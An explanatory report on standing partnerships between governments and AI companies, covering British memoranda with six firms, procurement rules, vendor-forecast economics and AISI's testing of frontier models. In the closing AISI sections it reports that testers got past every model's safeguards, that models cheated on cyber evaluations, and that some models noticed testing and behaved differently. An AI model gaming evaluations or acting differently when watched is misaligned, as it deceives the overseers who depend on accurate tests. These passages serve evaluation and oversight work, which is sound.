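# Standing partnerships between governments and AI companies: tracking capabilities and signalling public demand

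## What is a standing partnership between a government and an AI company?

A standing partnership between a government and an AI company is a continuing relationship in which the company tells officials what its next systems will probably be able to do, and officials tell the company which public problems they would like those systems to solve and what they might one day buy. The partnership is not itself a purchase. The British and American governments both have such relationships with firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

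The case for these partnerships starts from the fact that a government department plans its budgets and services over years, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Consult, a British tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes, is one example of how long government adoption can take. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team inside government that builds AI tools, first tested it on a live consultation in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page, i.AI plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, about two years later. Some tools are rolled out faster. Extract, which turns planning documents into data, went from development to every local authority in England in a year.

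The companies also learn what a new model can do before anyone else, because they can test it before release, and some models stay internal for a long time. If a department waits for the public launch to start writing requirements, those requirements will be out of date by the time it buys.

### Recommendation 33

The idea became a formal recommendation in Britain in January 2025, in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In recommendation 33 of 50, Clifford called for two-way partnerships with AI suppliers and startups, so that government could anticipate new developments and tell companies what the public sector wanted. Officials would meet companies' product teams to "understand upcoming releases and shape development by sharing their challenges".

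Product teams decide what goes into a release, so an official who reaches them early has some chance of changing it. A sales team can only offer products that exist or that the company has already decided to make.

Clifford placed the recommendation in the first phase of an approach called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". In the scan phase, government finds out what AI can currently do and matches those capabilities to its most pressing problems. In the pilot phase, it tries promising uses quickly and cheaply through prototypes or small purchases, then evaluates them and publishes the results. In the scale phase, it extends successful pilots beyond the organisations that ran them. Clifford's example of a tender at that scale was the NHS's AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

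In recommendation 32, Clifford called for a cross-government team to do horizon scanning and gather market intelligence, so that somebody in government could judge the companies' claims. In recommendation 43, he urged government to buy as both the AI sector's largest customer and a "market shaper", with contracts that require suppliers to keep assessing and adopting newer technology.

The government responded on the day of publication. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), DSIT agreed with recommendation 33 but undertook only to "explore" two-way partnerships and to give an update in summer 2025, whereas for recommendation 32 it promised to "build" the team. The difference in verbs may not mean much, since DSIT also promised to "explore" how to carry out most of the recommendations on public data. But it named no companies and set no budget or number of partnerships,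 so there was little anyone could later hold it to.

A year later, DSIT counted 38 of the 50 actions as met in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress update. The update is organised by theme and does not discuss recommendation 33 by number. The closest item is an "AI scan function" inside i.AI, which DSIT described as a single front door for companies and credited with speeding up procurement. By then DSIT had also signed statements of shared intent with several AI companies, and these fit Clifford's description fairly well.

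The Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) records that the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. A relationship meant to outlast any one contract also has to survive reorganisations like this.

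### Where it sits in the buying process

An ordinary public purchase begins with a need. For example, a department may find that it takes too long to answer letters and think software might help. It may then hold preliminary market engagement, which means lawful talks with suppliers before a tender opens. Next it publishes the tender, and suppliers bid. The department assesses the bids, awards a contract, and manages that contract until it ends. In some circumstances the law allows a direct award, without a competition.

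The British rules for the talks come from the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *The Procurement Act 2023 preliminary market engagement* (2025). Section 16 of the Act has a list of purposes that turn a conversation with suppliers into market engagement. In the UK government's *Guidance on Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024) there are six:

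- developing the buyer's requirements and its approach to the procurement
- designing the procedure, the conditions of participation or the award criteria
- preparing the tender notice and documents
- identifying suppliers that may be able to do the work
- identifying likely contract terms
- building suppliers' capacity for the contract in question

A buyer that talks to suppliers for any of these purposes must publish a notice about the engagement, or explain in the tender notice why it did not. It must also take steps to stop the participants from gaining an unfair advantage. If a supplier gains one anyway and the buyer cannot remove the advantage, the buyer must exclude that supplier from the competition.

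A standing partnership falls outside this sequence as long as no particular purchase is being considered. Under the guidance, not every meeting between officials and suppliers serves a section 16 purpose. Whether one does depends on its purpose and subject, not its formality. A chat over coffee about the requirements for a coming tender is market engagement, while a formal quarterly briefing on a company's research probably isn't.

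Recommendation 33 comes close to market engagement, though. An official who shares a department's problems with a product team, hoping to influence what the team builds, is doing something very like developing requirements. Under the guidance, market engagement can take place before anyone has decided to buy anything. If a tender on the same subject appears a year later, a losing bidder could reasonably ask whether the earlier meetings were market engagement.

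In *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a commentary published the day the plan came out, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells placed the plan's procurement implications mainly in the pilot and scale phases. That leaves scanning comparatively free of procurement rules. He also described how a company could get from a prototype to a large contract without facing a competitor. Under the Act, a public body can award a contract for developing a prototype directly. Under the official guidance of the time, the supplier would often keep the intellectual property, and the body could then award the contract for the full rollout directly as well, on the ground that only this supplier holds the rights. He did not discuss standing partnerships, but a company whose engineers already meet officials regularly is an obvious candidate when a department wants a prototype.

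### Five instruments

Governments use several kinds of agreement to learn from AI companies or to show them demand. The table gives the typical form of each.

| Instrument | What the company gives | What the government gives | Does it bind? | Does money move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | Information, expertise, sometimes early access to tools | Knowledge of public needs, contact with departments | Usually not | Usually not |
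| Model-testing agreement | Models to test before release, technical information | Test results and feedback | Usually voluntary | Not for the purchase of a product |
| Government-wide price deal | A discount open to many public bodies | An easier route to those customers | It fixes the offer, but need not oblige anyone to buy | When a public body places an order |
| Research and development contract | Work on a problem the government has set | Payment, and a real setting in which to try the result | Yes | Yes |
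| Advance market commitment | A new product that meets a stated specification | A promise to buy that product | Yes, if the product meets the specification | After the product exists |

An MoU is a signed statement of shared intent. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. It creates no financial commitments, and under its terms, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for public contracts. The MoU is therefore formally separate from purchasing, though officials could still get to know one company's products better than another's.

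Under a model-testing agreement, a company lets government specialists examine a model, often before its public release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre said in the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

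The categories overlap. The agreements that CAISI's predecessor made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 were essentially model-testing agreements, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* shows that each was formally an MoU. An agreement's label is therefore a poor guide to what the parties exchange.

A price deal is closer to ordinary purchasing. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges government purchasing, announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. It gives federal, state, local and tribal bodies a 50% discount on their use of ChatGPT models, with no minimum order or spending commitment. GSA had begun making such deals because agencies wanted to try AI tools before committing to what a GSA official called "a lengthy acquisition". The agreement guarantees OpenAI no revenue, but gives it a quick way to reach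 a very large number of public employees.

In a research and development contract, the government pays for something that is not yet on the market. Britain's scheme for these contracts is worth up to £100 million over its lifetime and is for UK-registered startups and small and medium-sized companies. Sovereign AI, the government unit in charge, explains in *Government as your customer* that public bodies set the problems and help companies prove their technology in real use by becoming early customers.

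An advance market commitment goes further, because the buyer commits before the product exists and pays only if it meets the specification. In June 2026 Britain set aside £150 million as an advance commitment to buy novel AI chips, part of a £1.1 billion programme described in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Ministers had suggested the idea earlier, with a smaller sum. According to the press report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the chips would have to meet performance standards, and the model was the government's purchase of Covid vaccines.

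Only the MoU and the testing agreement are strictly standing partnerships. The price deal is a borderline case because it lasts for years and does not oblige any agency to buy, but its purpose is to facilitate purchases. The other two are purchases or promises of purchases. They are included because a company that hears about a government's needs will want to know whether the government is likely to pay to have them met.

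### Learning and signalling

A standing partnership can help officials learn what is coming in time to plan for it. It can also signal demand. A demand signal is anything a government says or does that changes what suppliers expect it to buy. Even a non-binding MoU can be one, because suppliers may change their expectations when a minister signs a document with the head of an AI company, whether or not it includes financial commitments.

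A partnership can fail at one of its purposes and still achieve the other. Officials learn nothing useful about capabilities if the company's account of its next model is mistaken or leaves out the important part. A signal of public demand has no effect if the company doesn't believe the government will ever buy.

A government can give each purpose its own channel. In the United States, CAISI tests models while GSA negotiates prices. The British MoUs put both purposes in one document. Google DeepMind agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments (Gemini is Google's family of AI models) and to exchange technical information with AISI, including on signs that AI progress is speeding up. Similarly, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has one section on finding uses for advanced models across government and another on a possible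 programme for sharing technical information on capabilities and risks.

Partnerships handle capabilities and public demand together for practical reasons. An official who doesn't know what the next models can do will ask for the wrong thing, or for something the department could have had last year. A product team can't tell which of its plans are worth mentioning unless it knows the department's problems. So a useful conversation about either subject soon covers both. Briefing officials also takes up expensive engineers' time, and the prospect of sales gives a company one reason to do it. On the government's side, few people understand the technology well enough to hold these talks, and it would be odd to split them into two teams.

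But the combination affects what each side says. A product manager describing next year's model to a possible customer has a reason to make it sound good. An official describing a problem to a vendor may seem to be promising money that nobody has approved.

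## What has Britain agreed with AI companies, and what came of it?

Between February 2025 and June 2026, DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, NVIDIA, Cohere, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ElevenLabs. None of the six is legally binding. The most concrete product to follow is an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which Anthropic was still developing in March 2026. The largest investment linked to them was a data-centre project that OpenAI paused in April 2026.

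### What the agreements contain

The earliest agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. Its main aim is to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and use public services online. Anthropic and AISI would also continue their existing research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The parties listed other subjects they might take up, such as scientific research, the security of the AI supply chain and support for startups. They also planned to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to track AI adoption across the economy. Those data could help officials understand adoption, but they cover models already in use, so officials could learn little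 from them about the next model.

DSIT signed two more memoranda in June 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) concerns research on telecoms networks, including 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, intends to give a group of British universities access to software, computing power and training. DSIT's role is mainly to bring the company and the researchers together, and the parties left resources and timelines to later agreements. The memorandum doesn't cover government services or forthcoming AI models, so it is closer to research sponsorship than to the partnerships Clifford recommended.

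DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) fits Clifford's description better. Under it, Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, would explore uses for AI tools across the civil service, perhaps through pilots with i.AI. Cohere also agreed to give its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship schemes, one for specialists in other fields who want to learn AI methods and one for AI researchers from abroad. A section on defence covers training and possible help with developing policy positions. Asking a potential supplier for help with policy is sensitive. Cohere signed a parallel memorandum with the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

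In a July 2025 memorandum, DSIT and OpenAI agreed to look for uses of advanced models across government and in the private sector. They mentioned justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier for data centres to get planning permission and power. The UK government also announced that OpenAI planned to enlarge its London office, but this plan is not in the memorandum.

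The most detailed text is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed that December with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Google DeepMind would explore offering Gemini to government departments and try to develop a version based on England's national curriculum. British scientists would get priority access to four of its research tools, which generate hypotheses, design algorithms, analyse DNA and forecast the weather. The company would also help set up automated laboratories in Britain and give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

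DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) followed six months later. ElevenLabs makes AI voices, and the agreement is mostly about people who find government websites hard to use, including people with visual impairments, people with low literacy, and speakers of Welsh and other languages. The company and AISI would also continue studying whether listeners can tell an AI-generated voice from a human one.

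| Company and date | Public services | Infrastructure and research | Information about AI capabilities | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Explore tools for online information and services | Explore work on science, supply chains and startups | Continue research with AISI; use Economic Index data | None stated |
| NVIDIA, June 2025 | None | Software, computing and training for university telecoms research | None | None stated |
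| Cohere, June 2025 | Explore tools for civil servants; possible pilots | Models and expert support for research fellows | Possible research with AISI | None stated |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Identify uses across government | Possible role in AI Growth Zones | Possible new information-sharing programme with AISI | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Explore a Gemini offer for departments; try to develop a curriculum-based Gemini | Automated laboratories; priority access to science tools | Priority technical access for AISI; exchange on capabilities and the pace of progress | 36 months |
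| ElevenLabs, June 2026 | Explore accessible and multilingual services | Continued investment in its UK operations | Continue voice research with AISI | None stated |

### How the wording changed

The OpenAI agreement is short and cautiously worded. In each operative section, DSIT and the company agreed to a general aim and then listed things the work "may" include. The word is used this way five times and covers the cross-departmental projects, the Growth Zones and the new information-sharing programme, so OpenAI could decline all of these and still keep to the agreement.

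In the Google DeepMind text, "may" appears once, in the offer of engineering help to departments. Almost everything else is something the parties "will" do. This makes the text firmer, though less than it seems, because the verb after "will" is often weak. A company that "will explore" an offer can keep its word by holding a few meetings. The promises of access are stronger because they name who gets what, and a scientist can test the promise of research tools by asking for one. But the parties did not define "priority" access, so AISI might have it whether it gets a frontier model months before the public or only a day before.

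Google DeepMind also agreed to exchange a wider range of information than OpenAI did. OpenAI's agreement with DSIT mentions capabilities and security risks, and Google DeepMind's adds economic effects and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". Officials planning a service several years ahead have good reason to want those indicators, because a plan that assumes steady progress will go wrong if progress speeds up. The parties did not list the indicators or say how often the company would report them.

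Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a fixed term. It lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should expire around December 2028, and someone will have to decide before then whether to renew it. The other agreements have no end date, so one of them could lapse in practice without anyone having to decide or announce it.

None of the six is exclusive. By July 2025, civil servants were due to have access to tools from the three most prominent AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. In principle, the government could therefore compare what different companies told it.

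None of the six texts provides for the meetings with product teams that Clifford wanted in recommendation 33, or for a regular briefing on release plans. Most of the information about capabilities goes to AISI, which studies risks, while the clauses on public services are about finding uses for AI tools. A department designing a benefits service for 2028 needs to know how reliable and expensive that year's models will be, which is a different question from whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack. AISI could pass on what it learns, and DSIT and OpenAI wrote of deepening knowledge "across government", but they set out no way of doing so. Officials may hold these conversations without any published document mentioning them.

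### Criticism of the OpenAI agreement

The OpenAI memorandum attracted criticism as soon as it came out. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "very thin on detail". *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government*, an article on the technology site Engadget, described the agreed tasks as positive-sounding but vague. The memorandum contains no budget, timetable or named project.

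Data-rights campaigners also asked whether OpenAI would gain access to government records on citizens. According to BTW Media, DSIT replied that the memorandum did not give the company unrestricted access to public records, and that any sharing would need separate approval under data protection law. This was a fair account of the text, since the memorandum grants no access to data. But the memorandum contains no data safeguard either, so anyone who wanted reassurance had to rely on the department's statement.

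The Google DeepMind memorandum, which came five months later, does have a data clause. The parties must handle any shared data in line with privacy law, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. DSIT put in writing, for one company, roughly what it had told critics of the OpenAI deal.

### Products and pilots

In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the 18 March answer from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan named no deliverables, but referred the MP to the published memoranda, which contain no measurable targets, and gave examples of work in progress. His answer strongly suggests that DSIT had not agreed any such deliverables.

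The best of his examples was the GOV.UK assistant. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot the tool, which will guide people through government services and give them tailored advice. It starts with employment, helping people find work, get training and understand what support is available. Anthropic presented the project as building on the memorandum, which is plausible because the two parties had written in February 2025 that they would explore this kind of service. Thirteen months later Anthropic was still developing it. Nobody outside the process can tell whether DSIT would have chosen Anthropic without a memorandum.

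Narayan's example for OpenAI was less clear. He said the company was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation", but did not explain what this involved. A few days later, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT, responding to a freedom of information request, had confirmed that it had not undertaken any trials under the OpenAI memorandum in more than seven months. The request came from Valliance, a consultancy. Lagonsin (2026) explained in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* that Valliance had wanted to know what the government's priorities were, how many projects had got past the experimental stage, and when the public could expect to benefit.

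The two accounts are compatible, because DSIT was answering for its own trials and the Ministry of Justice could have been working with OpenAI separately. Valliance describes itself as an "AI-native" consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in faster adoption. But DSIT signed the memorandum, and one of its main commitments was to find uses for OpenAI's models across government. If it had run no trials after seven months, the partnership had produced very little of the practical experience that Clifford's pilot phase was supposed to provide.

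In a second answer on the same day, Narayan said Google DeepMind was opening its first automated research lab in Britain during 2026, which matches the clause on automated laboratories. He gave no example from Cohere or NVIDIA, but the question about deliverables had not covered them.

He also said that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic had led each company to fix dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing its models. This is a substantial benefit, but not much of it can be credited to the memoranda, because both companies were already working with AISI when they signed, and the texts describe the research as something to continue or expand.

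Narayan's second answer responded to a question about how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements since July 2024 were with companies headquartered in the UK. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he listed the five companies that had signed memoranda by then and said all had a "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". He did not give a number or address service agreements. For memoranda, the number is at most one, for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Strictly it is zero, because the party to that memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. ElevenLabs, which signed three months after the answer, is a partial exception, as its memorandum describes a company founded in the UK with its European headquarters in London. Some startups complain that this sort of arrangement favours large firms.

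Narayan could cite some investment. OpenAI had announced an expansion that would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. The government had previewed a bigger London office when it announced the memorandum, so the two are connected, but the company had its own reasons to recruit in a city with many AI researchers.

### Stargate UK

The infrastructure clause in the OpenAI memorandum led to the largest project, Stargate UK, and to the most visible setback, when OpenAI paused it. OpenAI announced the project with NVIDIA and the data-centre company Nscale in September 2025, two months after signing the memorandum. They planned to install 8,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, at sites in north-east England, and possibly expand to 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses'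 Stargate UK* traced the project to the memorandum and placed the affected sites in the AI Growth Zone around North Tyneside and Blyth.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The article also reports that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected stock market listing. If so, the British government could have done everything the company wanted on energy and regulation and still not have got the data centre.

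There are doubts about how solid the Stargate UK plan ever was. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Guardian newspaper, which found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. The Guardian had earlier found that the intended site for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard, with no evidence of construction.

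The pause did not breach the memorandum. OpenAI had agreed only that the partnership "may include exploring" a role in the Growth Zones, which left it free to drop the investment. But the pause shows the risk of counting announced investments as results, since they may not go ahead. In its January 2026 progress update, DSIT credited five AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It did not break the total down by project or separate announced money from money spent.

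Stargate UK was one of several announcements that accompanied the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum between the two governments. Google DeepMind promised in its own memorandum to support that deal. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) put the companies' combined pledges at £31 billion and described the deal in October 2026 as only partly revived. Talks had restarted, but the governments still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. A dispute between governments can therefore stall part of a company's memorandum with Britain even when the company keeps its side.

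### A front door for everyone else

Most AI companies have no memorandum and need another way to reach officials. The AI scan function in i.AI, which DSIT calls a "single front door" in its progress update, is meant to provide one. DSIT wrote one sentence about it and gave no figures for how many companies had used it, how many had then won work, or how much time it had saved.

A front door also differs slightly from a market scan, in which officials start from a public problem and look for technology that might solve it. Officials who staff a front door judge whatever companies bring them, and these tend to be the companies with the time and staff to make a good pitch. One team can do both jobs, but the update covers only the front door.

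DSIT has expressed its needs most precisely through tenders. In November 2025 it published one for a tool to help planning officers decide applications. The tool was meant to halve the processing time for the simplest cases, with regional trials by May 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. DSIT also developed "AI Accelerator Tenders", which are supposed to produce working products at regional scale within six months. The British memoranda are weak demand signals. A supplier can learn from the planning tender what to build, what it should achieve and by when, but from the OpenAI memorandum only that the government is interested in justice, defence and education. Memoranda can still be useful earlier, when a department doesn't yet know enough to write a tender.

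On 29 January 2026, alongside the progress update, DSIT launched a public dashboard that tracks each of the plan's 50 actions. The dashboard is a limited measure of recommendation 33, because the government had undertaken only to "explore" partnerships. It could fairly call the action complete after signing a few memoranda, even if no department ended up with a better service.

### After the break-up of DSIT

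Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). Kyle, who had signed the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda and was by then Business Secretary, lost his job in the same reshuffle. Kendall, who had signed the Google DeepMind memorandum, also left the government.

The agreements probably survived the reorganisation formally, because the government's party to the Google DeepMind memorandum is the Secretary of State for DSIT, "acting on behalf of the Crown", and the Crown outlasts any department. But the agreements are non-binding, so companies cannot enforce them against DSIT's successor, and their real status depends on whether ministers and officials continue the work. The Cabinet Office did not mention the memoranda in its fact sheet on the reorganisation,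 or two days later in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), its announcement of a new AI Taskforce.

The reorganisation divided the work between departments. AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, went to the culture department, along with telecoms. Science went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Anthropic's assistant is therefore on a website that belongs to one department, while another leads on the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind used to have a single counterpart for its whole memorandum. It now deals with the Cabinet Office on security and public services and, most likely, with the business department on laboratories and scientific research.

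In Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), Onwurah said that the departments receiving DSIT's policy areas might lack the capacity to give them enough attention. This would be a particular problem for voluntary partnerships, because officials who are short of time usually put legal duties and signed contracts first.

Some evidence points the other way. Narayan, who gave the March answers and signed the ElevenLabs memorandum, kept responsibility for AI and now attends Cabinet. Onwurah's September letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so one minister still covers most of the divided work. The AI Taskforce leads on AI adoption across the public sector, and its head, the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance,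 reports directly to the Prime Minister. The move also put AISI and the officials responsible for adoption in the same central department, which could make it easier for the people who plan services to learn about new models.

The testing relationships have continued. On 3 December 2026 the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore answered a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. He said in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that AISI still had strong relationships with frontier developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before deployment. Those relationships began before the memoranda and rest on regular work between technical staff, which may be why a change of government affected them so little.

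## How much can companies tell a government about coming capabilities?

A company can tell officials a good deal about a model it has already trained, but much less about the next one. How much officials should believe also depends on how they get the information. They can hear a briefing on the company's roadmap, see its internal measurements in confidence, use a product early, or have independent specialists test an unreleased model. Roadmap briefings are the easiest of these to fake, and independent tests are the hardest.

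### From roadmap briefings to independent tests

In a roadmap briefing, company staff describe what they expect to release and when. Officials can't check any of it at the time, and if the forecast turns out wrong, the company can say its plans changed. Internal measurements are somewhat harder to fake, because a specific number can later prove false. But the company still chooses what to measure, what counts as success and which results to show.

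In early use, a department tries the product on its own work. If the department picks 500 old planning applications and already knows how planning officers decided them, the company can do little to fake the result. Faking it is easier if the company proposes the task, or sends engineers who help with the trial but won't be there afterwards. In an independent test, outside specialists write the tasks, keep them secret and score the answers, so the company can't prepare its model for them.

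The information that is hardest to fake tends to come latest. A roadmap can cover a model that nobody has started to train, but testing has to wait until the model works. Early use may come only just before the public release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to offer it to all its paying users within days. A department designing a service for 2028 most needs to know about models that nobody can test yet, so it has to rely partly on forecasts.

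### Why a seller's forecast is weak evidence

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make, non-binding and impossible for the listener to verify. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something, the other makes a decision that affects them both, and their interests only partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel showed that the informed party can still communicate something, but only vaguely, and that the message gets vaguer as the two parties' interests diverge.

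Suppose that the quality of next year's model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The official wants to plan for the true figure, but the company wants the official to plan for a figure 10 points higher. If the official believed precise claims, the company would add 10 points to each. The official would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add 20, and so on until the precise claims meant nothing. In the version that Crawford and Sobel worked out in full, the official can learn only whether the quality is above or below 30. The company will report this honestly because, if its model is poor, it doesn't want the official to plan for an excellent one and end up with a failed project. If the company wanted the official to overestimate by 25 points or more, the official could learn nothing.

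AI companies and government departments share some interests, since a failed project embarrasses both. But the company gets the sale, while a late product mostly hurts the department. An official can therefore give some weight to a broad statement, such as that the next model will be much better at reading forms, but much less to a specific promise, such as that it will handle 90% of the department's casework by March.

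An example with invented numbers shows how little an official may learn from a vendor's assurance. Suppose that vendors promise 100 capabilities and 40 of them arrive on time. When an official asks whether each one will be on time, the vendor says yes for 38 of the 40 that will (95%) and for 42 of the 60 that won't (70%). Of those 80 yeses, 38 are right, or 47.5%. The official should have put the chance at 40% before asking, so a yes raises it by only 7.5 percentage points.

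Suppose the official instead arranges a hands-on test of each capability. Of the 40 that will arrive on time, 36 (90%) pass, and so do 9 (15%) of the 60 that won't. So 36 of the 45 capabilities that pass will arrive on time, which means a pass raises the chance of on-time arrival from 40% to 80%.

| Evidence | Positive result when the capability will arrive on time | Positive result when it won't | Chance of on-time arrival after a positive result |
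|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% |
| The vendor says yes | 95% | 70% | 47.5% |
| The capability passes a hands-on test | 90% | 15% | 80% |

The vendor is better than the test at recognising capabilities that will arrive, but its yes is weak evidence because it also says yes to most of those that won't. A vendor's no is much more informative, so officials should take it seriously. In this example the vendor says no 20 times and is wrong only twice, so a no cuts the chance that a capability will arrive from 40% to 10%.

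Crawford and Sobel modelled a single exchange, but a standing partnership lasts for years, so officials can record each forecast and later check it against what happened. If a vendor expected these checks and said yes for only 30% of the capabilities that would be late, its yes would raise the chance that a capability would arrive on time to 68%. The British memoranda don't provide for regular briefings on release plans, so officials would have to start this record on their own initiative.

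### What AISI has learned from testing models

AISI is the British government's main source of independent test results, which an ordinary department couldn't produce for itself. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the end of 2025. DSIT gave AISI £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review and had helped it grow to more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the companies whose models it tests.

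Until late 2025, AISI had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of results. AISI asked models questions with known answers, had them write long documents such as laboratory protocols, and tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, in simulated computer networks. Experts tried to break the models' safeguards, and volunteers attempted scientific tasks with and without AI help. In most of the automated tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model.

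| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
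| Expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours for a model released six months later |

Models at first scored below people with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions, but later scored up to 60% higher than them. In one study, people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

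AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although some systems took much more effort than others. It also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. A department buying a model therefore can't assume that the most capable one is also the hardest to misuse.

AISI warned readers not to treat its December 2025 trends report as a forecast, and the warning proved justified within months. In the report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, it was reporting that this length doubled every few months and that the pace had increased. AISI had also described models in the report as still struggling with realistic, multi-stage cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack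 on a small, weakly defended company network.

AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Perhaps no other public body was better placed to foresee this, yet the trend AISI had published a year earlier underestimated how quickly capabilities would improve.

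Independent tests can also be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Models sometimes reached a solution by a route that should not count, which produces false passes. If cheating raised the false-pass rate in the invented example from 15% to 40%, a pass would raise the chance of on-time arrival to only 60%. Tests can also produce false fails. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so a tester with little computing power may fail a model that could do the job.

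A model might also underperform on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that reasoned about doing so and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently.

### What a company knows first

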